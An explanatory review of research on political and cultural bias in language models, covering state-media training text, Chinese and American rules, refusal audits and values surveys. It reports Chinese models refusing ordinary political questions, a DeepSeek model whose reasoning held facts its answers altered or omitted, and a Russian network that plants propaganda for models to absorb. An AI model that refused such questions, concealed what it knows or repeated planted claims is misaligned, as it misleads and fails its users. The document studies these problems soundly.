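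A larger test used model judges and 828 questions about six countries. Claude Sonnet's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons, and the larger Claude Opus's were in 88.2%. The figure rose from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o. Larger models memorise more of their training text, so such a rise would be expected if the bias comes from that text, although these models also differ in ways their makers haven't disclosed. Several of the models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. If the models were just politer in Chinese, their answers about those two countries would have been more favourable too.

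Researchers wrote those questions, and ordinary users may ask different ones. The fifth study therefore used 822 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again answered more favourably in Chinese. The study also found that 30% of users' requests to ChatGPT about Chinese politics were for information or an opinion, while half were for text such as school essays and work documents, which can spread a slant to people who never used the chatbot.

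Because these two studies tested finished products, they can show a gap between languages but not which stage of development produced it. Bladon and Bent's comparison of base and post-trained models points to post-training instead.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

If control of the media causes the bias, it should also appear in countries other than China. The sixth study covered 37 countries, each with an official language that has at least 70% of its speakers there. Four GPT and Claude models answered about 134 questions on each country's leaders and institutions, in that language and in English, and a model judged which answer was more favourable.

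The rule about speakers exists because a government can dominate the text in a language only if few people write in it from elsewhere. Suppose that 80% of the text written inside a country is favourable to its government, compared with 40% of the text written abroad. If 95% of the text in the language comes from inside the country, 78% of a model's training text in that language is favourable. If only 30% comes from inside, the figure falls to 52%. Spanish, with some twenty national presses, resembles the second case, and Turkmen is closer to the first. Because the rule excludes Russia, the Arab states and Spanish America, the result can't simply be extended to them.

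The less press freedom a country had, the more strongly answers in its own language favoured its government relative to answers in English. In the freest countries, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. The pattern largely held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the language of comparison. It did not appear for questions about the United States or China in the same 37 languages, so answers in these languages are not simply more positive about governments in general.

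This remains a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also tend to differ from others in wealth and in how much text exists in their languages, and 37 countries are too few to separate these factors. Waight and colleagues concede that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that press control best explains the results of all six. One main limitation they name is that their collections capture only part of the state's direct intervention in the media and almost none of its indirect effects, so the match rates are probably too low. The other is that none of their experiments shows how a commercial model would answer if it had never seen text from a controlled press. They add that a company could remove the visible gap without removing the influence of official text, for instance by translating every question into English behind the scenes.

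The team repeated several of the studies in 2026 on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between a country's press freedom and the favourability of answers in its language relative to English. A straight line would account for about 79% of the variation between countries, but the correlation doesn't show how steep that line is, or how large the gap is. Messing's count of 38 countries apparently includes China, which the project's website plots beside the other 37 for reference. The newer models also completed far more of the official phrases than the older ones had.

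The rerun changed the original method in ways that affect the scores. According to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, a panel of six model judges rated most of the answers, whereas the original used one judge. The team also dropped every question that a model refused in either language. In the original study, the judge rated refusals too, and *Model Audit*, another page on the site, notes that a refusal typically loses to a real answer. Dropping them is reasonable, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions about the 37 countries, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's score therefore leaves out a third of the test, probably including many of the most sensitive questions.

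DeepSeek V4 Pro is also the hardest case for the text explanation. Its Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones in only 59% of comparisons, because the English answers already praised China's "whole-process people's democracy". In a direct comparison of models, its odds of giving the more pro-China answer were about 40 times those of the average model, in both languages. American and Chinese developers can collect much the same English text from the web, so a difference this large in English probably comes from how the company selected its data or from post-training.

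### Text planted for models to find

Russia may be deliberately targeting language models, though the argument so far doesn't depend on anyone doing so. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in many languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network has 150 sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, cites a count of 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, concluded that the network was probably meant for chatbots and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Security researchers would class it as data poisoning.

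Planted text can reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. It can enter the training data, in which case it stays in the model until the developer retrains the model. The chatbot can also find it in a web search while answering, which the operator can prevent by blocking the site. Most of the evidence on the Pravda network concerns web search, although commentators often cite it as proof that the training data is contaminated.

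The dispute began in March 2025, when NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread and reported that they repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions or its scoring rules, wrote obscure questions to get past safety filters, and counted answers in which the chatbot had flagged a claim as disinformation.

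They ran their own test with 13 questions. Five came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and five concerned details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. They put each question to four chatbots, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four of those used it to support the claim.

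The distribution of those 34 citations is the main evidence for their explanation. None came from the 96 answers about well-known claims, 14 came from the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions, and 20 came from the 160 answers about obscure details. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when asked about a data void, a topic that reliable sources hardly cover, and that successful grooming would have produced citations on every kind of topic.

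This inference is weaker than it looks, because a propagandist trying to influence chatbots would also do well to write about topics no one else covers, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers consider this possible but unlikely, because the network republishes pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately instead of concentrating on obscure topics. Lawfare takes the middle position that some of these failures are accidental and others result from deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. The test also used only English. Because its chatbots could search the web, it reveals little about what the models had learned in training.

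Later audits report very different rates, mainly because they use different questions. The highest rate comes from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). GDI, which rates news sites for disinformation risk, built all its questions from topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. These figures include answers that named the source and cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, the replies ranged from an unqualified yes to a statement that there was no evidence for it.

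In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe the largest of these audits. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with the Kremlin's narrative even when the question came from propaganda, and the share was lower for questions from ordinary news.

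The two findings are compatible. Let v be the share of users' questions that fall into a data void, Rᵥ the rate at which a chatbot presents false claims as true on those questions, and Rₒ the rate on all others. The overall rate is

R = vRᵥ + (1 − v)Rₒ

If Rᵥ is 20%, Rₒ is 1% and one question in fifty falls into a void, R is about 1.4%. GDI's estimate was close to Rᵥ, while Greene and Shapiro's was much closer to R. No one outside the AI companies knows v, and it may jump when a false story spreads quickly and people ask about it before reporters have checked it.

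Other audits use different measures. *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Washington think tank FDD, found that 57% of answers to about 180 questions on three conflicts cited state-aligned media. It counted Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency as state-aligned, along with Pravda, and an answer can cite a source without agreeing with it. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers about claims from a single Russian front organisation. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% refuted them outright.

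Web search also seems to produce a smaller language gap than training does. ISD, a research institute that studies disinformation, asked chatbots about the war in five languages and found Russian state-attributed sources in 12 of 60 results in Spanish and Italian, compared with 9 of 60 in German and French. The topic mattered more, with twice as many such citations on peace talks as on refugees. None of these four languages belongs mainly to a country with a tightly controlled press, so the result doesn't contradict the pattern in the 37 countries, but it suggests that the Pravda network doesn't explain differences between languages well.

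Evidence about training data is scarcer. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl and found about 40,000 pages from the network's English site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That is a tiny share, since a single monthly release of the archive holds about two billion pages, but it could matter on subjects about which little else exists. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that links to the network have also appeared in Wikipedia and in the notes that users attach to posts on X, so a developer who blocks the network's own sites may still collect its claims from there.

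To test whether archived propaganda ends up in a model, DFRLab gave a large base model from Meta the opening of a 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times. The model did not reproduce text from a Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, perhaps because Meta had filtered them out, or because no single text recurred often enough for the model to memorise it. Most Pravda articles are newer than this model, so the test couldn't include them. The test also doesn't show that the model would repeat the RT article's claims when a user asks about Ukraine, because DFRLab did not check whether the model's answers had changed.

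For now, the case that ordinary state media has shaped models is much stronger than the case that the Pravda network has. The wording of China's scripted press had a decade to spread across the Chinese web before developers collected the text, while the network's English pages entered the archive in large numbers only from late 2024. Some developers already filter their training data without waiting for proof of the network's influence. *TildeOpen LLM* removed every site under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network, and also filtered Russian-language text by topic. Filtering one language by topic is a larger intervention than blocking known propaganda sites, because it can remove honest Russian writing along with the propaganda, and the model then learns about those topics mainly from text in other languages.

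## The view that developers and the law put it there

Training text alone does not easily explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro praises China's political system in English too. Some researchers therefore think that a base model is close to neutral between countries and becomes biased when a company turns it into an assistant. The company has to obey national law and wants to keep its customers, and its staff choose sample answers that seem reasonable to people like themselves. This can produce a bias that nobody planned. If engineers mark down every answer that might get the company fined, they also train the model not to criticise the government that could fine it.

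A base model and the chat model made from it have learned from the same web text. If only the chat model prefers one country, the preference probably comes from post-training.

### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent made this comparison with seven pairs of models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. All the models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

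The researchers used 79 short disputes with blanks for the names of two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down with the loss of its crew. One government blames a navigation error, and the other calls the incursion deliberate. The researchers filled the blanks with the 28 possible pairings of eight countries, and each model had to choose the country that had acted more justifiably. The disputes were invented, so no historical record settles who was right. The researchers also wrote versions that swapped the aggressor and the defender, so that a model wouldn't score as pro-China just because it sympathises with victims. The main results come from the 31 disputes in which models usually reversed their answers when the question was reversed.

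The scores below are log-odds for English prompts, and a positive score favours China. The scores for the chat versions of GLM and Yi include the correction for answer format.

| Model and company | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba, China) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu, China) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan, China) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
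| Yi 1.5 (01.AI, China) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3 (Meta, US) | about −0.2 | −0.96 | about −0.75 |
| Gemma 4 (Google, US) | about −0.25 | −1.01 | about −0.75 |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral, France) | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 |

Qwen's base model scored just below zero, which was not clearly different from neutral (p = 0.15). Its chat model scored +2.91, which means odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training raised the score by 3.06 and multiplied the odds by about 21. Bladon and Bent describe the base model as trained mainly on Chinese text. They argue that if such text were enough to make a model favour China, this base model should have done so.

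Six of the seven families, all but Yi, moved towards their maker's side, but only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. The three Western models all moved away from China, though no law required Meta or Google to train them that way. If the shifts are real, they more likely come from the norms of the people who wrote and rated the sample answers, or from a side effect of training for something else, such as helpfulness.

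Qwen's preference was as strong in disputes over airspace and trade as in those over sovereignty and nuclear weapons, but it depended heavily on the opponent. It was +4.39 against Japan and +4.34 against the United States, compared with +0.78 against Indonesia. Bladon and Bent also replaced the real countries with eight invented ones, in case the model was repeating what it had learned about China's actual conduct. Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest, while Mistral rated Bretherland highest. When they instructed Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its score fell from +3.09 to +1.37, or from odds of about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

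### How much seven pairs can prove

Six out of seven is limited evidence. If each family were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight (binomial test, p = 0.125). A second test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. GLM's base model behaved so differently from the other six that Bladon and Bent suspect its training already included instruction data, which would mean it isn't a proper base model. Without GLM, the count is five out of six and the binomial p-value rises to 0.22.

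It is also unclear whether a base model with a near-zero score has no preference or has one that a multiple-choice question fails to bring out. Mistral's base model put only 0.04% of its probability on the two permitted answers, so its score carries very little information. Qwen's base model put 99.8% on them, which makes its score much more informative, but a model can choose between two letters without connecting them to what it has learned about the countries. Bladon and Bent concede that, in general, they can't tell whether post-training creates a preference or only lets the test detect an existing one.

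The results by language give some reason to suspect that the training text had already biased the base models. With Chinese prompts, all seven base models moved towards China, by 0.06 to 0.81. Five of the seven chat models did too, but on average the chat models did not move significantly further than their base models (p = 0.66). Qwen's chat model moved away from China, dropping to +1.92.

The study also doesn't identify which part of post-training matters, or whether any company intended the result. The models are much smaller than the ones most people use, and Qwen's preference almost vanished from its actual choices when it gave reasons first. But the study does show a large difference between two versions of one model that had learned from the same web text, which is hard to explain by that text alone.

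### What Chinese law demands

The invented disputes leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, the topics on which Chinese companies have the least freedom to choose their models' answers. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. Under Article 21, providers that break the rules face penalties set by China's existing laws on cybersecurity and data.

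A technical standard turns these general duties into a test. The first version, TC260-003, dates from February 2024, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, a provider must submit at least 2,000 test questions covering the listed risks, from violations of socialist values to discrimination and breaches of intellectual property. The model must either refuse or stay within approved limits on at least 90% of them, and it may refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions. Providers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords.

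The limit on wrongful refusals should stop companies from blocking everything that sounds political. But as CEIAS points out, the companies probably write the harmless questions themselves, and they can choose ones unrelated to any sensitive subject. A model can then pass even if it refuses many harmless questions about subjects such as elections or religion. The 90% threshold also allows one answer in ten to break the rules.

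Developers also run their own tests. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, Qwen and other major Chinese models have gone through special Chinese benchmarks, some of which check for political correctness as the Communist Party defines it.

The regulator enforces the rules by auditing models' answers on sensitive subjects. Between April and July 2025, it also ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. It reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 had improved the software that blocks sensitive content. The law therefore affects training text and filters as well as post-training. By November 2025, 611 AI services had registered.

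The Measures do not cover developers who offer no service to the public in China, so they do not directly apply to a copy of Qwen that a German company downloads and runs in Frankfurt. That copy still reflects the training that made the model acceptable in China, unless Alibaba trains a separate version for foreign users or the German company retrains it.

### Refusals and false answers about China

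In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Pan and Xu report the fullest test of models on the subjects this law restricts. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, generally 100 times each. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events censored on social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked.

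When prompted in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after the researchers left out the refusals.

The difference in accuracy is less clear. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist who was arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8% for Baichuan and ChatGLM and 6% to 10% for the American models. In the false answers, one model disputed that the dissident Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist, and another described internet censorship as lawful management that creates a clean online space. A third described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace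 Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu then tested explanations other than regulation. If Chinese models refused more because they were less capable, or were built for customers with different preferences, they should also refuse more on harmless subjects. But the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive questions, such as those about regulations and historical events that people in China may discuss openly. If the cause were Chinese training text, prompt language should matter most. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

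These comparisons are evidence against a general lack of skill, but weaker evidence against training text as the cause. Censors remove writing about sensitive events and leave writing about harmless ones, so a model trained on censored text would also do worst on sensitive questions. A small difference between languages does not rule out an effect of Chinese text either, because Waight and colleagues found that training on scripted Chinese news also changed a model's English answers. The refusals are better evidence for the developers' role. A gap in the training text can lead a model to invent a Japanese scientist, but it does not readily explain why a model would apologise and decline, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o never declined.

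ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one of the four released before the Measures took effect, which is another clue that the rules led to refusals. But it also grew out of academic research, which might equally explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu warn that their study, which compares models at particular moments, does not prove that the rules caused the refusals.

Later tests have used newer models, but most of these tests come from parties with a commercial interest in the results. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), an article on anoni.net, reports that the company Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. A language model acting as judge classed 98 of 113 answers to sensitive questions as censored. Interpretic doesn't name the judge, and it distributes a version of Qwen with the censorship removed, so it benefits if the original looks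 bad.

Aleph Alpha, a German company, competes with Chinese developers for government and business customers. In September 2026 it published a benchmark of 967 hand-picked questions on subjects sensitive in China. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused to answer about two thirds of the questions. Aleph Alpha's interest in the outcome is less worrying because it has published its method and sample answers. Still, "balanced" is a stricter standard than "not censored", and a company that picks the questions can choose ones its rivals will handle badly.

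Qwen has attracted the most attention because so many foreign companies build on it. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) puts its downloads at more than three billion and names Airbnb and Uber among its users. It also describes research which found that Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, and it calls the model "programmed for censorship", which implies intent. The most direct evidence of intent comes from Qwen's own answers. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that the China Media Project got Qwen3 to describe guidelines for keeping its answers about China positive. According to CEIAS, the guidelines called for neutrality and objectivity when the project asked about the United States, Kenya or Belgium. A model can make up an account of its own rules,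 so these answers do not prove that the guidelines exist, but the contrast between countries fits the law well.

A model may have learned about an event even if its answers deny it. CEIAS cites a 2025 paper by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, who found that DeepSeek's written reasoning contained sensitive facts that its final answers altered or left out.

Refusal has also become a poorer measure of the bias. Ozerov found that most recent Chinese models, apart from DeepSeek's latest, rarely refuse political questions and often endorse official positions instead. Counting only refusals would make these models appear to have become more open.

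### The official line in answers about other countries

If companies train models to recognise sensitive subjects, the models may react to them even when the question has nothing to do with China. CEIAS tested this in April 2026 by asking four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. The questions ranged from food and geography to elections, political opposition and surveillance. Claude scored each answer from 0 (no irrelevant mention of China) to 3 (an answer that barely addresses the country and sounds like official Chinese rhetoric).

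When asked how Australia views the current international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave one sentence about Australia and then described China's pursuit of peaceful development under the leadership of the Communist Party. On sensitive subjects, Kimi switched to official Chinese messages in about one answer in three, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about one in four. Whether the country was friendly or hostile to China made no difference. On ordinary subjects such as cuisine and history, the models did not switch to these messages unless the question was about Taiwan. When asked about Taiwanese food, Qwen began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

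CEIAS attributes this to China's rules, which require providers to show that their models can identify sensitive subjects. This is plausible, because web text about Australia rarely goes on to praise another country's ruling party. But the Mandarin results also support the explanation that the behavior comes from training text. On the ten most sensitive subjects, the share of answers in which China replaced the country asked about rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin.

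The average conceals large differences between companies:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

All four developers work under the same law and can collect the same Chinese text, so neither the law nor the available text can explain these differences by itself. The differences may come from how each company chose to comply, or from the companies that host the models. CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add system prompts or run modified versions. CEIAS also asked each question only once and used a single model to judge the answers, so small differences in the table mean little.

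Other results suggest that the law doesn't produce uniform models. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it said yes and called the abuses extensively documented. Chinese models also generally gave answers less favourable to China when told they were deployed at a company in the United States. Developers might have trained the models to be cautious in China, or the models might have learned from ordinary text that people in different countries expect different answers. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* describes a case that is harder to explain by text. When asked in Chinese and Danish whether negative foreign opinion of China threatens national security, Qwen openly discussed how the state manages public opinion. When asked in English, it followed the leadership's priorities more closely. This is only one question, but if the tilt came mainly from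 Chinese text, the Chinese answer should have been the most guarded.

Some models show the same bias even though their developers don't answer to a Chinese regulator. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, reports that Mistral Medium, a French model, answered "no" or denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, but in none of its ten answers in French and English. Another Mistral model refused in Chinese to write a tribute to the victims of Tiananmen, and sometimes cited Chinese law as the reason. Chinese law cannot have required this of a French company, so the bias more likely comes from Chinese text, whether from the web or from the output of other models.

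Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, an American model, followed the party line in 17% of its answers. Aleph Alpha suspects that it was affected by the output of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which generated about 3,500 of the 9.3 million examples in Nvidia's post-training data. That is roughly one example in 2,700, a small share to produce so large an effect, and Jarvis AI rightly treats the link as Aleph Alpha's interpretation. If it is correct, one company's compliance with Chinese law can influence models whose makers never had to comply and may not notice the influence.

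### American rules on political content

The United States has no counterpart to the Chinese Measures, but its government has begun to set political requirements for models too. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

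The order applies only to government purchases and does not require models to be approved before launch. A company can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. If a supplier breaks the terms and the agency ends the contract, the agency can make the supplier pay for removing the model. This gives companies a commercial reason to comply. Because training a separate model for the government is expensive, changes made for federal buyers could also reach everyone else.

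Both governments' rules are vague. Developers have to guess what an official will object to under "core socialist values" or "ideological dogmas", and the cautious response is to train against anything doubtful. The American order's main example of dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, so companies get more guidance about that kind of slant than about others. Unlike the Chinese standard, the order sets no test questions and no pass mark, so an outsider can't check whether a model meets it.

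There is little evidence so far on whether the order has changed any model. The American models in Pan and Xu's study all came out before it, so the order can't explain their low refusal rates. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare versions of a model from before and after July 2025 and account for everything else the company changed.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, may become a second source of pressure. An executive order of December 2025 told it to explain when that law overrides state laws that require developers to alter a model's truthful outputs, and the Commission published a proposed statement in July 2026. Under the order's reasoning, a state that makes a company change accurate answers, for instance to reduce differences between racial groups, could be forcing the company to deceive its customers. That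 argument depends on who decides which answers are accurate. A policy statement doesn't itself bind developers, so it could affect models only through later enforcement or if companies adjust their training in advance.

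## The view that models carry the values of a few societies

A model can suit some societies much better than others even if its developer excludes all state propaganda and faces no censorship. People in rich Western countries wrote a large share of the text that developers collect, and they also often rate the sample answers in post-training. A model trained this way learns their assumptions about family, religion and authority. Researchers who stress this source of bias argue that models express the values of English-speaking and Protestant European societies by default, and so fit most of the world badly. Developers may not notice, because an answer that matches a person's own values tends to look neutral.

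Training data comes unevenly from different parts of the world. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites a review of more than 1,800 datasets, the vast majority of which came from Europe and North America, followed by East Asia. Creators in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2%. To find out whether models' answers are uneven too, researchers need a record of what people in different countries believe.

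### The survey and the map

Most of these studies use the World Values Survey, which has asked people about religion, politics, family and work since 1981. Its seventh and latest wave surveyed 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of the survey's measures to draw a map of the world's values. Eight are single questions on happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, national pride, homosexuality and abortion. The other two are short indices, one of political priorities and one of the qualities people want children to learn.

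The two axes are the ones that Eren and colleagues used. Survival values, such as economic security and conformity, lie on the left and self-expression values, such as tolerance and personal autonomy, on the right, with traditional values at the bottom and secular ones at the top. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of the ten answers that capture most of the variation between people, and two of these sums become the coordinates:

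x = 1.81 · Σ wᵢzᵢ + 0.38
y = 1.61 · Σ vᵢzᵢ − 0.01

Here zᵢ is the standard score for question i, and wᵢ and vᵢ are its weights on the two axes. To place a model on the map, researchers ask it the same questions and apply the same weights. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues told the model to answer the happiness question as an average human being, with only a number from 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all happy).

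Suppose, using invented but reasonable figures, that people's answers average 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.75, and that happiness has a weight of −0.2 on the horizontal axis. A model that answers 2 has a standard score of 0.13, which moves it 0.05 to the left. A model that answers 1 has a score of −1.2, which moves it 0.43 to the right. A one-step change on one question therefore shifts the model by almost half a unit.

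The categories are open to dispute. The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) objects that some of the questions concern experience more than values. Whether people have signed a petition depends partly on whether signing one is safe, and a model has never been able to sign one. Inglehart had noted earlier that the self-expression axis appears in almost any broad survey of basic values. It also correlates at about 0.83 to 0.90 with indices of democracy, although the petition question may account for some of that correlation. These findings are good evidence that the map describes countries well, but they don't show that a model's answers to the ten questions are related in the way people's answers are.

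### What the first studies found

The first large comparison between a model and public opinion around the world did not use the map. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, took 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center and put them to one Anthropic model. For each question they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options with the shares of people in a country who chose them:

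S = (1/n) Σ [1 − JSD(P_model, P_country)]

The Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD) is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its training text was mostly English, and most of the people who rated its answers were North American. However, the researchers found that the amount of training on these ratings had no strong effect, so the raters may not be the main cause.

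A model's answers can differ widely from those of even the most similar country. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians chose it.

Tao and colleagues then placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the map with 107 countries and territories. (They first released the study in 2023 and published the final version in 2024.) All five models leaned towards self-expression. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and Libya and Ghana were almost as far away as Jordan. The models varied more on the other axis, with no trend from older to newer ones.

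Both teams also tried to correct this by naming a country in the prompt. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as an average person born and living in a given country, its mean distance from the real countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and it moved closer to 71% of them. The share was 78% for GPT-4 and 81% for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan. GPT-4o started so close to Finland that almost any change would have worsened the fit, but 2.43 is slightly more than the mean distance across all countries before the prompt named one.

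Durmus and colleagues also found that naming China or Russia brought the model's answers closer to those of Chinese or Russian respondents overall, but that some of the answers were caricatures. About 31% of Russians, and about as many Americans, say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When asked how a Russian would respond, the model gave that answer a probability of 73.9% and cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

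A national average can also describe almost nobody in the country. On a ten-point question about whether homosexuality is justifiable, a country split evenly between 1 and 10 averages 5.5, and so does a country split evenly between 5 and 6. Durmus and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing the full spread of answers, though they concede that it is unclear what a model should do when people within a country disagree. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) finds that prompts that name a country tend to produce answers that vary much less than those of real respondents.

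Differences within countries may strengthen the case against the models. *Implicit bias in digital health* reports that models better represent the health attitudes of internet users and of people with more education and income. A model that seems to fit a poor country fairly well may therefore fit only its urban graduates.

### Whether newer models lean the same way

The models' lean towards self-expression has been replicated, but their exact positions have not. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the exercise with twelve models. Two refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten were all on the self-expression half of the map, including four from the Chinese companies Alibaba and 01.AI. But changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units, about the distance between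 some countries. Since positions can shift that much, one result placing GPT-4o closest to Finland means little.

Nguyen and Ahmad also divided each model's variation between runs and wordings by the variation between models. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the variation within the model was larger. They conclude that the map positions reflect the survey method at least as much as the training text. The ratio is a good reason not to rank the models. It is weaker evidence about their shared lean, because if all the models gave equally Western answers, they would differ very little and the ratio would be high.

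Giving a model a job instead of a nationality barely moves its answers out of the same region. Eren and colleagues had five open models answer as members of 234 occupations, from accountant to dancer. Most fields of work stayed on the self-expression side, close to Protestant Europe. Auditors and cybersecurity analysts moved towards the more secular Confucian region, pastors towards Latin America, and police officers towards the centre of the map. No occupation came close to the centre of the African-Islamic region. The study measured how narrow the models' range is, but without a survey of real auditors or pastors it could not test whether the models misjudge the professions. All five models also came from American companies.

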